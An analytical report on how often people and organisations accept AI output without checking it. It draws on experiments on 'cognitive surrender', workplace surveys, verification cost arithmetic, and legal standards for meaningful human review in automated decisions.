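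The consultants used GPT-4 in 2023. Current models might well solve the same problem, so the 19-point gap doesn't measure how often consultants go wrong with AI today. The comparison is still useful, because the consultants without AI were colleagues with similar training, and more of them solved the problem. At least some of the people who went wrong with GPT-4 would therefore have been right without it.

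The experiment is also evidence for using AI. Wiles and colleagues cite it among the studies that found productivity gains from generative AI in office work. Consultants did better with the model on tasks it could handle, but they had difficulty recognising the task it couldn't.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

"Cognitive surrender", a term from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that the answer replaces both intuition and careful thought. Shaw and Nave work at the Wharton School, but their participants were recruited through a university laboratory and an online panel and were not executives. Across three experiments and a small online replication, 1,372 people answered 9,593 questions.

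Each participant got seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

Participants with AI access had a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each question, which they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to a random selection of questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. The experiment therefore measures how people react to an AI's errors, not how often a real chatbot makes them.

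The first experiment had 359 participants, a third of whom worked without the chatbot. The rest consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. People with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

The 80% covers only the questions on which people consulted the chatbot. Of all the questions where the chatbot would give a wrong answer, people asked for that answer and followed it on about 42%. The wrong answer was also the one that people tend to come up with by themselves, so some of those who "followed" it would have said 10 cents anyway. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. It means that a wrong chatbot led to about 14 fewer correct answers in every 100.

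Shaw and Nave also cannot observe directly whether people stopped thinking, so they infer it from the answers. A participant who worked through the puzzle and made the same mistake as the chatbot looks the same as one who copied its answer without reading the question.

Participants with the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who got more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked for a confidence rating after every question, and people were as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. Even so, a rating 10 points higher went with about 22% better odds of a correct answer.

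Some people were also much more likely than others to follow wrong answers. In the first experiment, participants whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer as participants with average trust. Participants who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow one. In the pooled data, so were people who enjoy effortful thinking.

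In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw described the work as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of AI use. Trick puzzles are a harsh test because they make the wrong answer feel obvious. An error in a grant score may be less tempting, but it may also be harder to find than an error in a puzzle answer, because a puzzle contains everything needed to solve it.

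### Time pressure

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the others had as long as they liked. Those with the time limit consulted the chatbot on 50% of the puzzles, compared with 54% for the others, and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% and 75%). Shaw and Nave had expected people in a hurry to rely on the chatbot more.

Time pressure did lower accuracy on a question people answered without the chatbot: 33% of those with a time limit were right, compared with 47% of those without one. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which explains some of the difference.

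Time pressure also made it harder to replace a bad answer with a good one. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one in about 20% of cases overall, but in only 6% under time pressure. The share who rejected the chatbot's answer and then made a mistake of their own rose by about 8 points, to 14%. A sceptical approver with ten minutes could similarly suspect that a list is wrong but not have time to work out what should be on it.

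A correct chatbot made up for the lack of time. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71% of the puzzles right when it was correct and 12% when it was wrong. The 71% was more than twice what people managed alone. People with the least time to check had the most to gain from a correct answer, which may be why organisations use these tools when a deadline is close.

### Payment and feedback

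The third experiment is the strongest evidence that people can reject bad advice. Just over half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. The other participants received neither the rewards nor the feedback.

The people who received payment and feedback became better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. They rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others, and followed 92% of its right answers, compared with 88%.

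| Condition | Right without the chatbot | Right when it was correct | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The first experiment therefore makes people look considerably less able to spot errors than they are. About a fifth of the wrong answers were caught only when people had a reason to try and regular proof that the chatbot was fallible. Another 58% got through even then, probably because some participants still didn't look closely and others looked but were fooled.

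Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback together, so it isn't clear which of them caused the effect. This matters for organisations because an employer can reward accuracy but can rarely tell a manager within seconds whether a decision was right. A foundation may not find out for years whether it funded the wrong project, and may never find out that it rejected the right one.

### When following the AI pays off

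A chatbot that was wrong half the time still helped people slightly in the first experiment. It raised their results by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered them by 14 when it was wrong. Averaging the two cases gives about 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone.

The same figures give a rough break-even point. If the chatbot is right on a share p of the questions, the percentage that people with access get right is

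71.0p + 31.5(1 − p)

This equals 45.8 when p is about 0.36, so a chatbot that was right only four times in ten would still have been better than none on these puzzles, assuming people kept using it in the same way.

The better people do on their own, the more accurate an AI has to be to help them. Based on the results for participants who received payment and feedback, the AI would have to be right about 53% of the time for them to do as well with it as without it. With a chatbot that was right about half the time, they got 63% of the puzzles right, almost the same as the 64% they managed alone. A specialist who would judge nine in ten grant applications correctly has much more to lose from a mediocre tool than a volunteer who would get half of them wrong.

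Accepting an AI's output without examining it can be defensible, but only if someone has measured how often the tool is right at the task in question. Shaw and Nave write that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice, and Skitka's students did slightly better overall with their imperfect flight computer, despite following many of its wrong instructions. In the documented cases, from the humanities grants to the Veterans Affairs contracts, nobody seems to have measured the tool's accuracy before using its output.

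People can also defer too little. Shaw and Nave cite earlier research in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Their own data include a milder case, in which participants under time pressure followed only 67% of the chatbot's right answers. In the second experiment, people who used the chatbot at most once did about as well as they would have without it, so they avoided its errors but gained nothing when it was right.

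### Are executives or experts any better at it?

None of these experiments compares executives with the people who work for them, so any claim that executives are especially easy or hard to fool is a guess. The Nvidia experiment included only managers and executives. A fifth of the managers in the BCG survey were executives, and nearly half were directors or vice-presidents, but Wiles and colleagues break down their results by AI use, industry and firm size, not by rank.

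The evidence on experts is only a little better. Everyone in the BCG study had at least two years' professional experience and reviewed this kind of document at least four times a year, yet they missed most of the errors. The study had no beginners for comparison, so we can't tell how much experience helped. The 2023 consultants were also professionals working on a business problem, and the model's output still misled some of them.

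Shaw and Nave's results suggest that reasoning ability helps with reasoning puzzles. Knowledge of the subject may matter more for spotting a false fact. A legal academic spotted the invented works in Deloitte's Australian report, and McDonald, the acting chairman of the humanities agency, objected to rationales that Fox and Cavanaugh had let through. These are single examples rather than a comparison of experts with novices, and Fox and Cavanaugh may not have cared whether the labels were right.

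### What reported failures can tell us about users

The known cases don't show that officials and executives are unable to recognise AI errors, because those cases came to light through lawsuits, inquiries and articles. When a manager notices a bad score and corrects it, none of these follows.

Suppose organisations use AI in 100,000 decisions and it gets 5,000 wrong. If staff catch 90% of the errors, 500 get through. If they catch 10%, 4,500 get through. Reporters and courts then uncover five of the errors that got through. Those five cases look the same at either catch rate, because they include only errors that staff missed.

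The selection can also make errors look rarer than they are. A wrongly rejected applicant rarely learns why, and the immigration recruits had little reason to complain about a shorter course. Such errors can stay hidden from everyone, including the organisation, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to how many get through. The cases do show that senior people in large organisations sometimes act on output that a simple comparison would have shown to be wrong.

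The material an approver sees may also contain no sign of an error. The humanities rationales were a lucky exception, because some were obviously absurd. A chair who gets a list of 60 names and no applications can't find a wrongful rejection, however capable they are.

A model may leave out doubts that would have led a reader to question its answer. In Okumura's tests, the warning about weak evidence appeared in only 1 of 200 responses to prompts that asked for a concrete recommendation or for reasons to support one. An executive reading any of the other 199 would have had no warning to notice.

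It helps to treat catching an error as a sequence of steps. The approver has to have the evidence, then look at it, and then notice the problem. As a rough formula:

P(catch) = P(has the evidence) × P(looks, given the evidence) × P(notices, given a look)

If an approver has the evidence half the time, looks at it in half of those cases, and notices 41% of the errors when looking, they would catch about 10% of all errors. This is only an illustration, because the first two figures are invented and the third comes from a different task. It shows how a manager who is reasonably good at finding errors can still miss most of them if they often lack the evidence or don't look at it.

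The BCG experiment is mostly about the last step, since the researchers gave people the documents to review, though some managers probably skimmed them. Shaw and Nave's puzzles also came with all the evidence, but people could easily avoid looking at it by using the chatbot, and the effect of payment and feedback suggests that many did. Surveys of working habits are a better source on how often people look at the evidence at all.

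In the documented cases, people often seem not to have checked the AI's output. The West Midlands officers were able to check a list of football results, but apparently nobody did. Fox couldn't name a ChatGPT rationale that he had overruled, which is at least as consistent with not reading them as with reading them all and noticing nothing wrong.

McDonald got through all three steps and objected in writing, but the letters went out the next day anyway.

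## How often does AI output go unchecked, and why?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often organisations act on AI output without checking it. In surveys from 2026, the share of workers who say they verify it ranges from 24% to 79%. The reasons for skipping checks are clearer. Checking takes time from the person who does it, while most of the loss from a missed error usually falls on someone else. Checking seems even less worthwhile when errors are rare or when a colleague is supposed to be checking too.

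### Counting reported incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of alleged harms and near misses involving AI. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 entries from 2015 to 2025 for cases in which people had relied on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation, and found 147 (11%).

GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each labelled every entry from its title and description, and an entry counted as overreliance only if all three models labelled it that way. One of the researchers then labelled 100 entries by hand without seeing the models' answers. The two sets of labels matched on 78 entries, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53. Ibrahim and colleagues consider this good enough to describe trends but not to support stronger claims.

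Requiring all three models to agree may have excluded many real cases. In the hand-labelled sample, the models flagged 37 entries. The researcher found overreliance in 26 of those and in 11 of the 63 unflagged entries. If those rates held for the whole database, about 310 entries, or 23%, would involve overreliance. This estimate is loose because it depends on one person's labels, and because the paper describes the sample as half flagged and half unflagged, which doesn't match the figure of 37.

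Neither 11% nor 23% measures how often AI output goes unchecked, because the database leaves out cases where the output was right or someone caught the mistake. Incident counts also depend on how a database is built. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives 1,460 incidents for the AI Incident Database and 9,218 for a similar monitor run by the OECD. The OECD monitor can split one event into several entries when news reports appear weeks apart. The paper adds that AI harms are so underreported that even a database with some double counting probably gives a lower bound for most of them.

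### What workers say about checking

Most of the newest surveys of workers come from companies with something to sell. *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* (Cawley, 2026) reports on a survey for O'Reilly, and *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work* (Cawley, 2026) reports on one for Use.AI. Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report* and AlphaSense's *The 2026 State of AI for Business and Finance* present those companies' own surveys, and HR Dive summarises one by Connext.

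| Sponsor | What it sells | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly, October 2026 | Technology training | 2,000 UK workers | 24% verify AI answers, and 39% have acted on one that proved inaccurate or unsuitable |
| Use.AI, October 2026 | AI tools | 8,316 adults | 34% have forwarded AI work unchecked, and 58% have no rules for checking it |
| Resume Now, April 2026 | Résumé services | Over 1,000 US workers | 35% review AI output rarely or only occasionally |
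| AlphaSense, 2026 | AI research software | AI users in business and finance | 79% verify AI output always or often, and 62% say a bad output has "burned" them |
| Connext, January 2026 | Outsourced staff | 1,000 US workers who use AI | 37% say AI is right without fixes most of the time |

A training company gains from finding that workers need training, and an outsourcing company gains from finding that AI needs human help, though these interests don't make the figures false. The questions also differ, so someone who has forwarded unchecked work once would count towards Use.AI's 34% but could still verify output "often" and count towards AlphaSense's 79%.

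People tend to overstate their good habits and understate their bad ones, so the 34% is more likely to be too low than too high, and the 79% is more likely to be too high. "Verify" may also mean only rereading the text. Workers can't report errors they never noticed, so O'Reilly's 39% counts only those who found an error.

University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) asked more detailed questions in 47 countries, though the answers date from 2024. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, sells advice on AI. Among employees who use AI, 66% said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it. That includes 24% who did so "rarely", which leaves 42% who did it sometimes or more often. On average, about half said they engaged critically with AI most of the time or always. The survey was anonymous, but the researchers warn that people may have understated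 careless use.

Figures on how much output whole organisations review are older. In a McKinsey survey published in March 2025, 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its content before use, according to IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows*. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that 30% said few outputs were reviewed, which IDM explains as a fifth or less. People in professional services were much more likely than others to say that everything was reviewed, yet Deloitte, a professional services firm, delivered two reports with false references. Respondents were describing colleagues' work, most of which they can't have seen, so some may have been repeating the official policy.

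### How far do executives defer to AI?

According to Fortune (2025), a much-quoted March 2025 survey by the software company SAP found that 44% of executives defer to AI's reasoning over their own and 38% trust it to make business decisions for them. But Shein (2025), in *Trust AI or Peers More for Advice?*, describes the 44% as people who *would* let AI override a decision they had planned, so the figure doesn't show that any of them has done it. SAP also sells AI products to the kind of executive it surveyed.

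A newer survey, from March 2026, by the data software company Confluent, asked 200 leaders of private companies in the UK about their actual use of AI. Solis reports in *AI Is Changing More Than Work, It’s Rewiring Executive Decision-Making* that 62% used AI for most of their decisions, 46% relied on it more than on colleagues, and 70% second-guessed themselves when its output conflicted with their view. The 70% is hard to interpret, because reconsidering a decision after contrary advice is often sensible.

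Confluent's 62% is also hard to reconcile with a much larger survey by economists including Nicholas Bloom, who asked more than 6,000 senior executives in four countries how much they used AI at work. Nearly 70% used it for less than an hour a week, including 28% who never used it, according to Fortune (2026). Few people could use AI for most of their decisions in under an hour a week. Confluent's sample may contain unusually heavy users, or its respondents may have counted reports that their staff prepared with AI. The larger survey is probably a better guide to how much executives consult AI themselves, but it doesn't measure how much AI-generated material reaches them through other people, as it reached McDonald at the humanities agency.

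Consultancies report more use than the economists found. In a 2026 survey of business leaders, Deloitte found that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support decisions, though "regularly" could mean only a few minutes a week. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Half said AI helped them make better decisions, but nobody tested whether those decisions were better.

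People can also use AI in decisions without trusting it. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) summarises a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, paid for by the software company SAS. Nearly 90% said that AI agents played some part in decisions at their organisation, but only 66% said they trusted such agents, so more than a fifth must work in places where agents they don't trust help to make decisions. The survey doesn't show whether those people check the agents' output more carefully.

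### When a check is worth making

A check is worth making if, on average, it saves more than it costs:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance of an error, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss from an undetected error, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose an AI-generated supplier assessment has a 2% chance of containing a serious error, which would cost £50,000 if missed. A check costs £100 in staff time and would find the error 60% of the time. The check would therefore save 0.02 × 0.6 × £50,000 = £600 on average, six times what it costs.

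Now suppose the employee who would do the check bears only 5% of the loss, perhaps through a smaller bonus. The same check is then worth £30 to that employee. If the £100 of time comes out of their evening or makes them miss a target, they are better off skipping it.

With these figures, the organisation gains from checking if more than about 1 output in 300 contains such an error, but the employee gains only if more than 1 in 15 does. Between those rates, a sensible employee will skip checks that the organisation needs. An organisation can narrow the gap by setting aside paid time for checking, which makes it less of a burden on the employee, or by rewarding accuracy. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment combined with feedback made people reject more wrong answers.

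People also have to guess how often the system is wrong, and they may guess too low. Ibrahim and colleagues describe earlier models of reliance in which people weigh how likely the system is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and how much is at stake. A fluent, confident answer can make the system seem more likely to be right without being more accurate.

An organisation may not check AI output because it bears too little of the loss from mistakes. If a foundation wrongly rejects one project and funds another that is nearly as good, it loses very little, but the rejected applicant may lose a year's salary. The foundation can save money by skipping checks that would be well worth making if it counted the applicant's loss too. The two officials who made the lists of humanities grants to cancel bore none of the grantees' losses. The cancelled grants averaged about $70,000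 each, and comparing a one-line rationale with the project description would have taken a minute or two.

### Several reviewers

An organisation might try to catch more errors by having several people review the same output. If three reviewers work independently and each catches half of the errors, 12.5% (0.5³) get past all three.

If each reviewer assumes that another has checked, most errors pass. For example, if three reviewers only skim and each catches 10% of errors, 73% (0.9³) get through, compared with 50% for one careful reviewer who catches half. The three let through more errors than the careful reviewer if each catches less than about 21%.

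Reviewers can also fail without being careless. If all three look for the same warning signs, such as odd phrasing, they will tend to miss the same errors. At the extreme, if they miss exactly the same ones, 50% of errors get through no matter how many people review the output.

Relying on earlier reviewers is sometimes reasonable. In the supplier example, if each review catches half of the remaining errors, the first is worth £500 to the organisation, the second £250, the third £125 and the fourth about £63. The fourth review costs more than it saves, but only if the first three reviewers checked the output. If none of them did, the fourth review is worth the full £500. The fourth reviewer usually sees three signatures and can't tell whether the people who signed had checked anything.

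There is little direct evidence on how often people skip checks of AI output for this reason, but the known cases offer some hints. The engineer behind the Veterans Affairs tool said he knew others would vet his list, and the governments that hired Deloitte may have assumed the firm had checked its references.

### Deadlines and volume

In Confluent's survey, 92% of leaders said decision-making had sped up over the past three years, and 82% said they had to choose between a fast decision and an informed one. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that employees under more strain at work also used AI more complacently. The correlation was 0.31, so differences in strain account for only about a tenth of the variation in complacent use. The direction of cause is also unclear, because people who rely carelessly on AI may end up under strain from fixing the results.

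A deadline doesn't necessarily make people trust AI more, though. In Shaw and Nave's study, people under a time limit were less able to correct the AI's wrong answers but no more likely to follow them.

The volume of AI output makes it hard to check even without a deadline. A model can score 300 applications in minutes, but a person who spends 20 minutes checking each one needs 100 hours. In the Use.AI survey, 39% of respondents said checking AI work had taken longer than doing the work would have.

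Some employees may not feel free to do such tasks without AI. TechRadar's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* describes a JobAssist survey in which 63% of workers had employers who encouraged or expected them to use AI for at least some tasks. About half (52%) had used it even when they believed they could finish faster without it. An employee who has to use AI but has no time to check its output properly can save time only by checking less.

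### Hidden AI use

In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 57% of employees had at some point presented AI-generated content as their own or avoided revealing that they had used AI. In the Resume Now survey, only 15% said they used AI without telling their manager. The two results are compatible because the first figure includes people who did this rarely and people who hid their AI use from someone other than a manager.

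A reader who doesn't know that a text came from AI has less reason to look for typical AI errors, such as references to works that don't exist. But knowing may not help much, since the managers in the BCG experiment caught no more errors on average when they thought an AI tool had written the document. Disclosure may help more by letting the reader ask for the prompt and the source material.

Banning AI may do more to hide its use than to stop it. Employees whose organisation had banned generative AI were the most likely to report using AI against the rules (67%, compared with 33% where there was no policy). This comparison exaggerates the effect of a ban, because any use breaks a ban, while an organisation without a policy has fewer rules to break. Even so, 67% is a high rate of use for a prohibited tool.

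Managers may also hear too little about the errors that staff find. In the JobAssist survey, 34% of workers had held back negative feedback about AI because their leaders encouraged its use. If the people who decide how much checking to require don't hear about disappointing results, they will think the tool is more accurate than it is.

### Vigilance when errors are rare

People are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated a similar effect in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. Participants missed about 7% of the target objects when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did, although the objects were no harder to see. They had got used to finding nothing and gave up sooner.

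The students in Skitka's flying experiment had a computer aid that rarely failed, and they often missed the events it didn't announce. But Skitka didn't vary how often the aid failed, so the students may have missed those events because they had an aid, rather than because it rarely failed.

Reading a grant application is very different from searching an image, so the size of Wolfe's effect may not carry over, but the reason for it probably does. A programme officer who has checked 200 scores against the applications and found no mistakes has seen no benefit from the work, and will find it hard to read the next application as carefully.

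Frequent errors don't keep people alert if people don't notice them. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people who got no feedback still followed most of its wrong answers. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that employees' trust in AI at work fell between 2022 and 2024 in 10 of the 17 countries for which they had data for both years. They suggest that people had come across hallucinations and adjusted their expectations, but didn't test this.

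### Do better models help?

A more accurate model leaves people fewer errors to catch, but it also gives them less reason to check. Suppose an old model makes errors in 10% of its outputs and reviewers catch 60% of them, so 4% of outputs go out wrong. If everyone stops checking after a new model replaces it, fewer errors get through than before at an error rate of 2%, but more get through at 5%.

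Under the cost condition, employees who aren't lazy could still stop checking as AI improves. In the supplier example, when the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the value of the check to the employee falls from £150 to £30, while the check still costs the employee £100. The employee then has a good reason to stop, although the check is still worth £600 to the organisation.

Organisations may also use better models for more decisions. An organisation that makes ten times as many decisions with a model that errs one-fifth as often will have twice as many errors. Some of those decisions may be more important than any it would have given the old model. The remaining errors could also be harder to find if the new model no longer makes the obvious ones.

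The size of these effects isn't yet clear. Ibrahim and colleagues found that reported overreliance incidents increased as more people used AI, and remained a substantial share of all incidents. Nobody knows how many times people used AI in those years, so we can't tell whether they became more careless. A study would need to follow the same staff as their tools improved, and measure how often they checked the output and how many errors they missed.

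### The case for skipping checks

An organisation that checked everything would waste much of the time that AI saves. Suppose a model sorts applications only to decide which ones a reader opens first, and misplacing one causes a delay that costs £200. With the same 2% error rate and 60% chance of finding the error, a check is worth £2.40, so it would not make sense to spend £100 on it.

Deloitte recommends Amazon's distinction between "one-way doors", decisions that are hard to reverse, and "two-way doors", decisions that people can make quickly because they can go back. A mistake usually does less harm if someone can undo it, though someone has to notice it first. A foundation can in principle withdraw a rejection letter, but an applicant who never learns that the score was wrong won't ask it to.

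Some checks aren't worth making because they are unlikely to find anything. If the check in the supplier example found only 10% of errors, it would be worth exactly the £100 it costs. A check can also make the result worse if the reviewer "corrects" something that was right. The managers in the BCG experiment raised many false alarms.

Any case for skipping checks depends on the tool's error rate, which an organisation that has never checked doesn't know. If a reviewer thoroughly examines 100 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 3%. At that rate, a £100 check on a £50,000 decision is worth about £900. The reviewer would need to find no errors in about 900 outputs to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 in 300, where the check stops paying for itself. For a decision where a mistake costs £500, 100 outputs without an error would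 be more than enough to justify skipping the check.

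## Is a human's final approval enough?

A human's final approval isn't enough if the approver sees only the AI's output, has no time to look further or can't stop the decision. In 2026 the UK's data protection regulator found that many employers were probably letting software decide whom to reject, while believing that their managers made the decision. EU and UK law treat a decision as automated when the human involvement is a formality. Researchers disagree about whether requiring human review improves decisions or mainly makes bad tools look acceptable.

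Organisations often mention human review when someone criticises their use of AI, as the Department of Veterans Affairs did over its contract tool. After a council member spotted odd-looking images on the City of Atlanta's social media, the city's communications chief said that her team reviews all content before publication, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *‘AI slop’ resolution seeks to reel in city’s use of artificial intelligence* (2026). FOX 5 Atlanta's *Should officials use AI to write laws?* reports that a Fulton County commissioner accused of using AI to write a resolution replied that the County Attorney's office reviews all work. Both statements may be true, but they show only that somebody had a chance to object, not what that person looked at.

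### Employers who say a manager decides

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to more than 30 employers about tools that score job applicants. Most believed their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose who went through to the next stage. *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's report on these conversations, concludes that many were probably making solely automated decisions.

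The ICO's report chapter *Meaningful human involvement* says the regulator frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. In one case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and shows the manager the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. Although the manager clicks the button to reject the red candidates, the ICO treats those rejections as automated decisions.

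This manager had the evidence on the screen and had been told to read it, but there were probably too many applications. One company in the ICO's *Key findings* gets around 10,000 applications a year for 100 jobs. Spending three minutes on each would take one person 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks. Avoiding that work is a large part of the reason to buy such a tool.

A manager who looks only at the top of a ranking also finds only one kind of mistake. Interviewing the candidates rated green will show the manager that some are unsuitable, but not that a candidate rated red was better. Over time the tool may look more accurate than it is, because the manager never sees its wrongful rejections.

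The ICO's evidence has limits. The employers volunteered, the work was not an audit, and the report doesn't name any employer or tool. It also doesn't cover outcomes, so it can't show how many good candidates were rejected. Employers willing to talk to a regulator may be more careful than most, so the problem could be worse elsewhere. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, which sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

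### Ontario's AI note-takers

Ontario's government approved 20 suppliers of "AI scribes", which listen to medical appointments and write the notes. Like AI rankings, these tools rely on a human check, since a doctor is supposed to correct the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose the suppliers.

The procurement agency, Supply Ontario, had sent every bidder the same two simulated appointments, and medical professionals had compared the resulting notes with the recordings. They found errors in the notes from all 20 approved suppliers:

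- Nine systems made things up, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

The evaluators did their job, but their findings had little effect on the result. Accuracy was worth about 4% of the score (20 of 530 points), while a presence in Ontario was worth 30%. A supplier needed 371 points to be approved, with no minimum for any single criterion, so it could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed.

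That left the doctors to catch the errors. OntarioMD, which advises doctors on technology, told them to review the notes, but the software didn't have to make them confirm that they had. The auditor general recommended adding such a confirmation, and Supply Ontario agreed to work out whether it was feasible. Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give security, bias and accuracy more weight, arguing that its mandatory and technical criteria together already weighted them appropriately.

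A confirmation button would create a record of who accepted the notes, but a busy doctor can click it without reading. Doctors have an advantage over the hiring managers because they were at the appointment and can compare the notes with what they remember. They should notice a wrong drug but may miss the omission of a sentence about the patient's mood, particularly at the end of a long day. The audit didn't measure how many errors doctors caught or whether any patient came to harm, and two recordings per system are too few to estimate an error rate in real clinics.

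The auditor general found a similar gap in a system that will use facial recognition to check people's identities online. In a 2022 report, the supplier called its test group of 214 people "too small", and the responsible ministry had not challenged this. The ministry has since said it is testing with a more diverse group and offering an in-person alternative, but the auditor general has not verified this.

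### The Kingsland ordinances

For his investigation *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (Transformer, November 2026), journalist Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, which has about 20,000 people, handed over his entire ChatGPT history. It contained 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

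On 23 December 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT a set of data centre rules proposed in another Georgia county, DeKalb, and asked it to "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia". ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. The city council passed the ordinance 3–0 in March 2026, after one member praised it and said they didn't know who had put it together.

When Hsieh showed Spell evidence that ChatGPT had written whole ordinances, Spell replied that "every single ordinance does get human review". Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, which summarises the investigation, describes several things that a careful reviewer might have caught:

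- The data centre ordinance referred to a Heavy Industrial zoning district, which Kingsland's code reportedly doesn't have.
- It let the city manager approve alternatives to the required cooling system, a power that Kingsland normally gives to its council or planning commission.
- An earlier ordinance, on preventing contaminated water from flowing back into the supply, came with a $25 annual fee for each device. The city's water superintendent, Brian Gaddy, said the fee should have been charged only once.

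The logs don't prove that Spell's statement was false. Gaddy said he had read the water ordinance before it went to the council, although he didn't recognise its $50 inspection fee when Hsieh asked about it. The council also voted on each ordinance. So people did review at least some of the text, but the errors still became law.

The logs show that after drafting the water ordinance, ChatGPT offered to produce a "fully formatted" version, and Spell answered "yes" 40 seconds later. He was asking for another draft, so the 40 seconds don't measure how long he spent reviewing the final one. The council approved the package almost word for word two weeks later. Spell could have read it carefully on paper in between, which the chat log wouldn't record. But if anyone did review it closely, they changed very little.

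In May 2026 the city announced that staff had reviewed the data centre ordinance and decided it needed more work, including on how it fitted the zoning rules (News4JAX, *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules*, 2026). Staff could therefore see a problem once they checked the text for one, but they did so two months after the council had passed it.

The problems may not all be due to ChatGPT, since someone adapting DeKalb's rules by hand could also have left in a district that Kingsland lacks. The council repealed the ordinance on 11 May after a local environmental group complained that the city had skipped a public hearing. Spell disputes that the law required one, but if skipping it was a mistake, it was a human one. Kingsland stands out partly because Spell released everything, while some other governments refused, so its logs aren't evidence of how common this way of working is.

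### When a decision counts as automated

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a job application can be such a decision. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

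An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human signature. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case was about credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a company that supplies job candidates' fit scores if a hiring manager almost always follows them.

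The UK replaced its inherited version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated analysis of someone's personal characteristics. The same test appears in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the parallel rules for law enforcement. A fit score is a form of profiling, so the more closely a manager follows it, the weaker the claim that the manager made the decision.

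Under the ICO's more practical version of the test, a person must have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A recruiter passes if they read every candidate's score, answers and CV before deciding. Someone who helped set up the scoring model months earlier doesn't, because they had no influence over the decision about any particular candidate. The rules don't cover a fixed yes-or-no filter, such as whether an applicant has the right to work in the UK, because the ICO doesn't regard enforcing a static rule as making a decision.

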